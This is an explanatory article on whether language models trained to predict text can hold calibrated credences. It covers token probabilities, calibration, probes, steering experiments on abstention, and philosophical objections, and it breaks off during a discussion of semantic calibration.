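# Can a model trained to predict text represent that a claim is unlikely to be true?

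## What it means for a language model to treat a claim as unlikely

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large models of this kind. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its predictions fit a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, yet the resulting models often answer factual questions correctly, and researchers routinely speak of how confident a model is in an answer. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such a program can doubt a claim to some degree, as a person might doubt a rumour. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use the word "unlikely" for several different things when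 they talk about these models.

### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

Models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of layers, where each token's list picks up information from the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. At the end the network produces one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a last step called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

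$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, typically 1 in training. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with invented logits of 5 for "Louisiana", 3 for "the" and −3 for "banana". The softmax then gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. Raising $T$ to 2 flattens these to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

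The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. After the question "Who directed Fight Club?", the probability of the answer "David Fincher" is the probability of "David" times the probability of "Fincher" given "David". Keeling and Street give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, where the whole sequence has a probability of $0.8^{50}$, or roughly one in 70,000. So a long true sentence can have a tiny probability even when the model predicted every word of it well.

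Training has two phases. In pretraining, the network receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the actual next token. It does this by reducing the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. On average, it is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Developers then train it further, on example answers or with rewards for answers that score well, so that it follows instructions and answers questions. It is then called a post-trained model.

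What one can infer from a model's probabilities depends on how it was trained. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that pretraining fits a whole distribution, whereas a reward applies to one output at a time. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a base model trained on accurate reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.7. A model rewarded for guessing the next toss does best by putting all its probability on "heads", although developers usually add a penalty that keeps it near the distribution it learned in pretraining.

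### Three meanings of "unlikely"

What the multiplication yields is the probability that somebody writes the sentence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, break that number into parts. Their subject is grammar, but the formula is useful for truth as well:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The string $s$ is the sentence on the page, $m$ is a message that a writer might want to express, and $g$ records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. $P(m)$ is the probability that someone sets out to express the message, and it can be tiny even when the message is true. "Cordelia went to the store" is a less probable string than "He went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-2, an early language model, gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower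 probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people mostly write about one moon.

A language model assigns probabilities to particular wordings, but the same claim can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't show that the model treats the claim as unlikely to be true. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed how this distorts a model's probabilities. "Computer" and "PC" can be the same answer, but they share a fixed amount of probability, so each looks less likely than the answer is. One can add up the probabilities of the different wordings, but Wagner and Abend note that it quickly becomes hard to decide which wordings belong together. For instance, it is unclear whether "probably heads" should count towards "heads".

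Finally, a claim can be unfamiliar, meaning that the training text held little or nothing about it. This is a fact about the model's history, and it is compatible with the claim's being true or false. Real examples fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Paris is the capital of France. | Penguins can fly. |
| Unfamiliar | Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. | Kazuo Tanaka received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. |

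Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the claims about Paris and penguins. The award example comes from a question in SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 hard factual questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned the question into multiple choice in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Another model wrote the wrong options and offered Tanaka as the one most like the right answer.

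"Penguins can fly" is short, uses common words, and concerns a subject that comes up in quizzes and children's books. A model could easily give it a higher probability than either sentence about the award, and ranking sentences by probability would then put a falsehood above a truth. The two award sentences are about equally unlikely to be written, but only one is true. A sensible reader who knew nothing about the award would give both a low credence, because many engineers could have won it and the reader wouldn't know which one did. The reader's low credence in "Penguins can fly" would instead come from knowledge about penguins.

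Putting a claim in the lower row involves some guesswork about the training text. Lists of award winners are public, so a large model may have been trained on this one. GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, answered 63.7% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, although some of the wrong options (such as "Golden Gate" for the award) are easy to rule out.

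### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true. In philosophy, the word usually means a state of mind that helps explain what someone does. Keeling and Street conclude that language models may plausibly have such states, but that the evidence so far is inconclusive. Even so, there are two standard tests of whether a number taken from a model behaves as a good credence would.

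Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often claims turn out to be true. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid describes a forecaster who assigns probabilities to a series of events. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Claims can be tested the same way, by checking whether about 30% of those given a probability of 30% are true.

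A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are true, and a forecaster who knows only that total gives every claim a probability of 0.6. Exactly 60% of the claims are true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 0.9 to 500 of the claims, of which 450 are true, and 0.3 to the other 500, of which 150 are true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful, because the probabilities show which claims are more likely to be true.

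Only the second forecaster has discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counted as half. The forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the second scores 0.81. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.15.

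A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly between true and false claims but be badly calibrated, for example by giving 0.99 to every true claim and 0.95 to every false one. This is easy to fix by rescaling the numbers, given some claims with known answers. Rescaling cannot help a forecaster who gives 0.6 to everything, because every claim would still get the same number. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities, which were much too extreme, by dividing its logits by 4.1, a figure they fitted on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Afterward, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 5 percentage points, and the AUROC was 0.90.

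Even a well-calibrated credence does not indicate the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the outcome, which more knowledge of the process would not remove. A credence of one half is appropriate both for the claim that a fair coin will land heads, where the uncertainty is aleatoric, and for the claim that the Milky Way holds an even number of stars, where it is epistemic.

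### Where a credence could show

Researchers have looked for a model's credences in four places. The examples, mostly from Keeling and Street, concern the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- The probability of an answer token: give the model the claim followed by "True or False?", and read off the probability of "True".
- The spread of repeated answers: ask who directed the film 100 times. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the credence is apparently about 0.95. If it comes back 40 times, with Sofia Coppola on 35 and Quentin Tarantino on 25, it is nearer 0.4.
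- The internal activations: train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the activations whether a claim is true.
- The words the model outputs: ask how confident it is, and take "75%" at face value.

When an answer is one token long, its frequency over repeated trials approaches the probability the model assigns to that token as the number of trials grows, provided the sampling settings don't alter the distribution. Lowering the temperature, for example, makes the answers vary less without changing what the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution, but they add that nobody has explained why the frequencies should reflect a credence even then.

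The different places where a model can represent likelihood may disagree. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested cases in which a model knows a probability distribution and has to draw outcomes from it. Across 27 distributions, the model's own outcome probabilities had a median error of 0.37 in total variation, meaning that 37% of the probability was on the wrong outcomes. The researchers computed this directly from the token probabilities, so chance in the sampling cannot explain it. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but they helped predict the models' behavior even after accounting for token probabilities. A decoder trained on the activations found more information than either measure contained.

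### Carrying, using and reporting

There are three separate questions: whether a model carries information about a claim's truth, whether that information affects what the model does, and whether the model's words convey it.

Carrying is the weakest sense, since it requires only that some outside method can extract the information. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. It compared how often measures based on each model's token probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one with how often a probe on the model's activations did. The probe did better in every model, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced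 it once in 1,000 attempts. The models therefore carried information that their output did not show, but the result does not establish whether the rest of the network ever uses it.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If someone pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They let the model abstain, took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, and added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed confidence down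 and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it up.

The swing is large, but some of it may come from how the researchers defined high confidence. They defined it as a wide margin between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the direction they added probably also pushes directly against abstaining. Their results for GPT-4o avoid this problem but are correlational. They measured the model's confidence in a first round that had no option to abstain, and it predicted which questions the model declined in a later round. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

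A chatbot's user sees the confidence that the model reports. A model might output "I'm about 90% sure" because an internal estimate produced those words, or because people write such things in similar contexts. Reports of the second kind could still be well calibrated if the people being imitated were. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers evidence for the first explanation in the models it studied. It finds that a representation of confidence forms while the model is producing its answer, before any request for a rating, and that the later rating is based largely on that representation.

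### Four views

Four views shape the debate over whether training a model to predict the next token can lead it to represent a claim as unlikely to be true. A person can consistently accept several of these views because they don't all answer the same question.

1. Word probabilities are not probabilities of truth, because they describe what people write, and people do not write things in proportion to how often they are true.
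2. Learning to predict text produces calibrated probabilities, because the log loss penalises a model whose confidence is out of line with what actually comes next.
3. A calibrated text generator must state some falsehoods, because no pattern in the training text gives away an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.
4. A single probability cannot separate ignorance from chance, because one half is the right number both for a fair coin and for a yes-or-no question about which one knows nothing.

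## The view that word probabilities are not probabilities of truth

Pretraining makes a model better at predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. The training algorithm treats a man's address in a novel the same way as one in a biography. Some philosophers conclude that a language model has no concern for truth, or that it is misleading to say it has beliefs. Wagner and Abend make the more technical objection that the probability of a word and the probability of an event measure different things.

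### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater make the philosophical case most bluntly in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk that people produce without caring whether it is true. Liars have to consider what is true because they are trying to hide it, whereas a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read doesn't consider it, even though some of his sentences may be true.

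Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its output is true, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, they presumably match what its developers built it to do, which on this account is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. Hicks and colleagues call the result "soft bullshit". "Hard bullshit" would also involve an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, and they claim only that ChatGPT may produce it, because that depends on disputed theories of intention. They also object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, because they think the same process produces ChatGPT's true and false sentences.

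Hicks and colleagues accept that likely text tends to be true, because people are right more often than chance, but they point out that a good bluffer also gets a lot right. They also don't think connecting the model to a database solves the problem, because the model would still write its queries and use the results by estimating which text is likely.

This argument concerns aims, and a system can be indifferent to truth in this sense and still contain an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. A thermometer has no aims, but its reading carries information about the temperature. The bluffing student may have a fair idea of which of his claims are shaky. One would have to look inside a system to find out whether it contains such an estimate. The premise about design is also weaker for post-trained models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) agree that pretraining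 puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they note that developers add other rewards afterwards. These can include rewards for correct answers.

### When to speak of belief

Shanahan (2024) is more cautious in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He had written in an earlier paper that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that a next-token predictor cannot have beliefs. He replies that he never intended a claim about what models ultimately are, and wishes he had expressed himself more carefully. He is asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief".

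The answer depends on how much of a system surrounds the model, which does nothing until someone runs it as part of a larger program. Shanahan finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the model itself, but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because we normally use that word for creatures that act and find things out. For example, someone who wants to know whether a pot is full of water can look inside and change what she says.

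A simple chatbot can't do this. It consists of the model plus two loops, one that samples a reply token by token and another that alternates between the user and the program. Shanahan doesn't mind people saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" something, since the shorthand helps them make sense of the conversation. But he would add caveats, and fewer as developers add images, web pages, the ability to run code and finally a robot body.

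Many current chatbots accept images and search the web, so by this standard, talking about their beliefs is less misleading than talking about a base model's. But the standard applies to the whole system, so it doesn't settle whether the model inside contains anything that works as a degree of doubt.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form, meaning the text itself, cannot connect its words to the world. In their thought experiment, as Goldstein and Levinstein retell it, two people on separate islands send each other messages through a cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns how the islanders use the word "tree" and can imitate one of them well. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus can't see the catapult, and nobody has mentioned one before,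 so supposedly it can neither understand what a catapult is nor predict how one would work. If this is right, a model trained only on text can give a sentence about catapults a low probability, but it cannot doubt the claim, because nothing in the model is about catapults.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain connects the model to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. The chain need not start from the thing represented. A barometer indicates a storm because falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. They add that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about whatever produces the text, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

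They don't claim to know what the octopus can represent, and they concede that there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses about the world. They also note that many models now take in more than text, so the argument would not cover those models even if it were sound. For text-only models, the catapult is an unusually hard case because the octopus has no earlier messages about catapults to learn from. A real model's training text includes a great deal about catapults by people who have built them, watched them and argued about how they work. The thought experiment is more worrying for claims about subjects that the training text hardly mentions.

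### Three tasks with different right answers

Wagner and Abend need no theory of meaning or belief for their argument. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they separate three tasks that people might want a language model to do:

- **Estimating the distribution of text:** give each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the kind of text that the model trained on.
- **Predicting the best response:** return a single output, which earns a score according to how good or accurate it is.
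- **Estimating the probability of events:** give each outcome the probability that it happens, using text that people wrote for other purposes.

Their example is again the coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 70% of the time. Suppose people also prefer to write about heads, so 80% of written reports are of heads. Both figures are invented, but Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

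| Task | What the output should match | Right probability for "heads" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating the distribution of text | How often people write "heads" | 0.8 |
| Predicting the best response | The likelier outcome, every time | 1 |
| Estimating the probability of events | How often the coin lands heads | 0.7 |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, rewarding correct guesses favours a model that outputs "heads" with probability 1. That model is right 70% of the time, while one that outputs "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

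A small change in a prompt can change the task. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should reflect how often "are" comes next in real text. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common next word. Wagner and Abend think both numbers can be correct, though other researchers had treated the gap between them as a failing in the models.

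They also work out when the probability of a word would equal the probability of an event. If the text comes from someone guessing a coin toss he hasn't seen, the two are equal only when his estimate of the coin's bias is right and he guesses heads exactly as often as he thinks the coin lands heads. People who want to guess correctly have no reason to guess heads at that rate.

This gives Wagner and Abend a new explanation for the common finding that question-answering models are overconfident. Suppose that two models both have March 22, 1958 as their best guess for the birthday of a man called Mark Bils, but one has much better grounds for it. Both should output that date every time, since neither has a better candidate. The date would then have a probability of 1 in both models, so the probability would not show which model had better grounds. They regard it as a category error to read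 that 1 as 100% confidence.

Real models fall short of this ideal, which keeps their probabilities informative. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's token probabilities were much too extreme, as Wagner and Abend would expect, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones well. They could not have done so if GPT-4o had put all its probability on its best guess every time. So the argument explains why one shouldn't take these probabilities at face value, but ignoring them would go too far.

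Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability in its output, which they call second-order prediction. The best output for the coin is then "70%", and rewarding accuracy no longer conflicts with reporting the odds. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always states 70% averages 0.21 over many tosses, while one who always states 100% averages 0.30.

They acknowledge that models often state inaccurate probabilities, and that nobody could list every possible short story with a number beside it. But they see the inaccuracy as a weakness of particular models, which ordinary post-training can reduce. Fixing the word probabilities would mean changing the data or the loss.

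That contrast seems too sharp. "70%" is also a string of tokens, and people write "90% sure" far more often than "87% sure", so a model can pick up a habit of writing certain numbers, just as it can with "heads". Removing those habits would also take suitable data, such as forecasts scored against what happened. More importantly, the proposal assumes that the network can work out a probability to report. Wagner and Abend's argument is about where to look for a model's estimate, and it gives no reason to think that there isn't one.

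### Where words and the world come apart

At least three mechanisms can separate the probability of a sentence from the probability that it is true, and each has a different remedy.

#### Split wordings

Suppose a model is in effect 90% confident that a factory closed because of a flood, and it splits that 90% evenly among 30 phrasings, such as "a flood", "flooding" and "the river burst its banks". Each phrasing gets 3%. If the other 10% all goes to "a strike", then "a strike" is the most probable single answer, even though the model is more confident that a flood was the cause. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

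An easy remedy is to put the claim in the prompt and ask the model to answer "True" or "False". The prompt already contains the claim, so it no longer matters how rarely people write it, and the answer takes only one token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "True", 0.15 to "False" and 0.40 to all other tokens, then "True" has three quarters of the probability assigned to the two answers.

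The figure can still mislead if the model favours one of the two words regardless of the claim. Asking about the claim's negation as well can reveal this. For example, a model favours "True" if it gives that word a probability of 0.8 both for "The factory closed because of a flood" and for its negation. Wagner and Abend's main point also applies here, because rewarding the model for picking the right word pushes that word's probability towards 1.

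The other remedy is to add up the answers that mean the same thing:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w\,:\,\phi(w) = y} P(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $w$ is a possible wording of the answer, and $\phi(w)$ is the event that the wording describes. For the flood, the sum is 30 × 3%, or 90%. Nobody can list every possible wording, so researchers sample many answers and group them by meaning.

Grouping wordings by meaning works best for short answers. For these, adding up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing mostly solves the problem of splitting. The totals can be well calibrated, which is called semantic calibration, even when no single wording's probability is a good guide to whether the answer is true.

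#### Reporting bias

People tend to leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite work by Paik and colleagues, who found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

Suppose, for example, that people write about 1,000 bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green, and mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 50% of the green ones. That produces 18 mentions of yellow and 50 of green. A perfect model of this text would give "green" a probability of 74% whenever a writer was about to name a banana's colour, although only 10% of the bananas are green.

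Adding up answers by meaning doesn't help, since it only gives a better count of how often people call bananas green. But one can correct the error from the text if one knows how often people mention each colour. If they mention it for 2% of yellow bananas and 50% of green ones, dividing 18 by 0.02 gives the 900 yellow bananas, and dividing 50 by 0.5 gives the 100 green ones. Nobody knows these rates for every subject, but a prompt can sometimes correct the error by getting the model to predict a different kind of writer. For example, someone answering the question "What colour is a ripe banana?" will write "yellow" even though it is obvious.

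Wagner and Abend's analysis supports this. If the prompt establishes that a witness saw the coin land and always reports the result faithfully, an ideal model's probability for "heads" equals the probability that the coin lands heads. They consider such conditions rare in practice, and they are surely right about text in general. For a plain factual question, a prompt may come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

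#### Repeated myths

A falsehood can also be more common in writing than its correction. Wagner and Abend discuss a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% weren't sure. A model that reproduced these proportions would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. Wagner and Abend argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should give that claim a probability far below 10%. Raw internet text may be a worse guide than the survey because, unlike a pollster's sample, it isn't representative.

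A model can address this problem by conditioning on the kind of source. Imagine 1,000 passages about a myth. Of these, 950 are casual posts, and 900 of those repeat the myth. The other 50 are reference articles, and only 2 of those repeat it. A model that ignored the source would give the myth a probability of 90% everywhere. A model that used the writing style to distinguish the sources would give it 95% in a casual post and 4% in a reference article. The second model's average log loss on the disputed point would be about 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the first. So pretraining rewards a model for learning who tends to repeat the myth, even though most of the text is wrong.

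Post-training can then make the model answer as the better sources would. The result is something like a vote among everyone who has written about the question, with more weight given to answers that are relevant and come from the kinds of sources that tend to be right. Such a vote could be more accurate than nearly any individual voter, for the same reason that averaging many forecasts often beats a single forecaster. The comparison is only rough, since models can also solve new problems that have no earlier answers to count.

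In a vote of this kind, an answer's share can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is true. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A credence of 60%, the share of people giving the right answer, would be much too low. But if most of them copied the answer from one another, the majority is hardly more reliable than a single person. Text on the internet contains a lot of copying, and a model would have to discount it to avoid counting one claim repeated 100 times as 100 pieces of evidence. Weighting the sources also doesn't correct an error that all the good sources share, or help with a claim that none of them discusses.

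### Whether prediction rewards tracking the truth

These remedies assume that the network contains information about what is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) defends that possibility against a claim in an early version of Shanahan's first paper that the mechanisms by which a model predicts words, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she will do badly without accurate beliefs about the companies she invests in. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it kept track of what is true.

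Goldstein and Levinstein make the same reply and add that the skeptical argument would also cast doubt on whether humans have beliefs. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, but nobody infers from this that people have no beliefs.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) question whether models are only next-token predictors. At a low level of description, a model only does arithmetic. People call it a next-token predictor because developers trained it to predict tokens, and this description explains more than the arithmetic does. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski see no reason to stop at this level if a higher one explains even more.

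The octopus example shows how estimating whether a claim is true might help with prediction. Suppose one islander reports that the well has run dry. If the report is true, messages over the next few days will probably mention carrying water from the stream, and perhaps a plan to dig a new well, but they won't if the islander was joking. An octopus with a good estimate of whether the report was true could predict those later messages better than one that only knew which words usually follow "the well".

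Some evidence suggests that training on text alone can produce this sort of estimate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The model learned to output mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. So the model had learned to represent the state of the board from the moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that other researchers have suggested the model uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general principles, to get from the board to a move.

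Othello is a favourable case, though, because the list of moves contains no errors. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, so representing the position is very useful for predicting the moves well. People who write on the internet, by contrast, can be mistaken, joke or copy each other. In the popular myth example, a model could get the lower loss by learning what casual posters write and what reference articles contain, without representing which of them is right.

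A separate estimate of whether a claim is true would be useful to a model when the same fact affects many different texts. Whether a war has ended changes what soldiers, bankers and novelists write for years, and representing that fact once is simpler than learning each consequence separately. Whether Sugeno or Tanaka won an engineering award in 2010 affects almost no other text. Training a model to predict text should therefore reward tracking the truth much more for some claims than for others.

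Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that there is always pressure to form accurate beliefs. Biologists and philosophers have described environments in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and even some in which an organism does better without beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

### What survives

The probability of a sentence is not a credence, because a true claim and a false one can be equally unlikely to be written, as with the two sentences about the engineering award. None of the replies shows otherwise, because each replaces the sentence's probability with a different measurement, such as the probability of "True" once the sentence is in the prompt.

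Even if a next-token predictor's word probabilities are not probabilities of truth, the model may still have credences, just as a car has a speed that its odometer doesn't show.

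## The view that learning to predict text produces calibrated probabilities

There is a simple argument that a network trained only to predict text could nevertheless arrive at calibrated credences. It has three premises:

1. Text contains evidence about which claims are true.
2. A large enough network can compute a credence from that evidence.
3. The log loss rewards a network for doing so wherever the next words depend on whether a claim is true.

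Suppose a local newspaper reports a rumour that a bridge will close for repairs, and a later article contains the words "On Monday the bridge". The next word might be "closed" or "stayed", as in "stayed open". The earlier text contains clues about which is more likely, such as who started the rumour and whether the council confirmed it. If 60% of rumours with these clues prove true, and newspapers follow up true and false rumours equally often, the model gets the lowest loss by giving "closed" a probability of 60%. To do that, it has to estimate in some form how likely the rumour is to be true.

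If the premises hold, learning to predict text is compatible with having calibrated credences. Whether existing models have them depends on what training produces.

### Why the log loss favours the true frequency

The premise about the log loss has a short proof behind it. Suppose that claims of some kind turn out true with frequency $p$, and a model gives each of them the probability $q$. Its average log loss is

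$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

and the slope of this curve is

$$L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability $q$ equals the true frequency $p$.

The same holds for a choice among many tokens. If token $k$ comes next with frequency $p_k$ and the model gives it $q_k$, then the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because $\ln x$ is never greater than $x-1$. Taking every $p_k$ to be above zero,

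$$\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}-1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0$$

The two sides are equal only when every $q_k$ matches $p_k$. Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper", and the Brier score is also proper.

The size of the penalty matters as much as its direction. If 60% of the claims are true and a model gives each of them 70%, its average loss is 0.696 instead of 0.673. The difference is about 0.023 nats per prediction, a nat being the unit of log loss when one uses natural logarithms. Larger errors cost much more:

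| Probability given when 60% is right | Extra log loss per prediction (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.023 |
| 0.80 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.311 |
| 0.99 | 1.175 |

Doubling a small error in a predicted probability roughly quadruples the expected log loss it adds. Training on the log loss therefore penalizes gross overconfidence heavily and being a few percentage points off only slightly.

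### Calibration without perfect prediction

The proof describes a model that reaches the lowest possible loss, and no real model does. Training searches only among the predictors that the network can represent, and these are unlikely to include one that gives the true probabilities. So the proof alone doesn't explain why an imperfect model should be calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that a model does not have to be perfect to be close to calibrated. It is enough that no simple adjustment of its outputs after training, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would lower the loss by much. They also proved the converse, that such adjustments can lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model only slightly.

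The adjustments in their theorem have to be smooth, so they can't change 0.700 to 0.6 and 0.701 to 0.9. The theorem guarantees a correspondingly smooth version of calibration. Błasiok and colleagues consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet the theorem's condition, since training is good at finding easy improvements, such as reducing the loss by 0.023 nats on many predictions just by lowering the network's confidence.

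A forecaster can pass this test with little knowledge. The forecaster who gives 0.6 to all of 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true, passes because changing 0.6 to any other number would raise the loss. The better-informed forecaster who gives 0.9 to half of the claims and 0.3 to the other half also passes, but has an average log loss of 0.47 instead of 0.67. Better discrimination therefore also lowers the log loss, and the reduction here is about nine times what the forecaster in the earlier example would get by correcting 70% to 60%.

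### From tokens to meanings

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem applies to systems that output a probability for each possible answer, as an image classifier does. But a language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and one answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues asked whether training on tokens could still produce calibrated probabilities for meanings.

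As in the flood example, they group answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. A function $B$ assigns each answer to its group, and $\pi_x(k)$ is the total for question $x$ and group $k$. Let $k^*$ be the group with the highest probability. The model's semantic confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$, and the model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$\Pr\left[\,B_x(y) = k^* \;\middle|\; \pi_x(k^*) = c\,\right] = c$$

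where $y$ is the reference answer. Among the questions on which the model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning should be right 70% of the time. The mathematics works for any way of grouping answers, including silly ones such as grouping by first letter, and a model may be calibrated for some groupings and not for others.

Nakkiran and colleagues connect pretraining to semantic calibration by a chain with three links. They proved only one of them in full.

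Nakkiran and colleagues extended the earlier result to groups of answers. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping exactly when no adjustment from a certain family lowers its loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer in the top group by the same factor, which may depend on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, a factor of 0.64 brings its confidence down to 60% and lowers its average loss on those questions by 0.023 nats. They also proved an approximate version. For the log loss, it implies that if a model has an average calibration error of $d$, some adjustment would lower its loss by at least $2d^2$ nats per question. So if no adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.001 nats per question, the calibration error is at most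 about 0.022.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that a base model has already made every such improvement that is easy for it to learn. They find this plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible overall. They also cite a theorem that partly supports it. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then once the loss has been minimised over slightly larger networks, those adjustments can reduce it only a little further.

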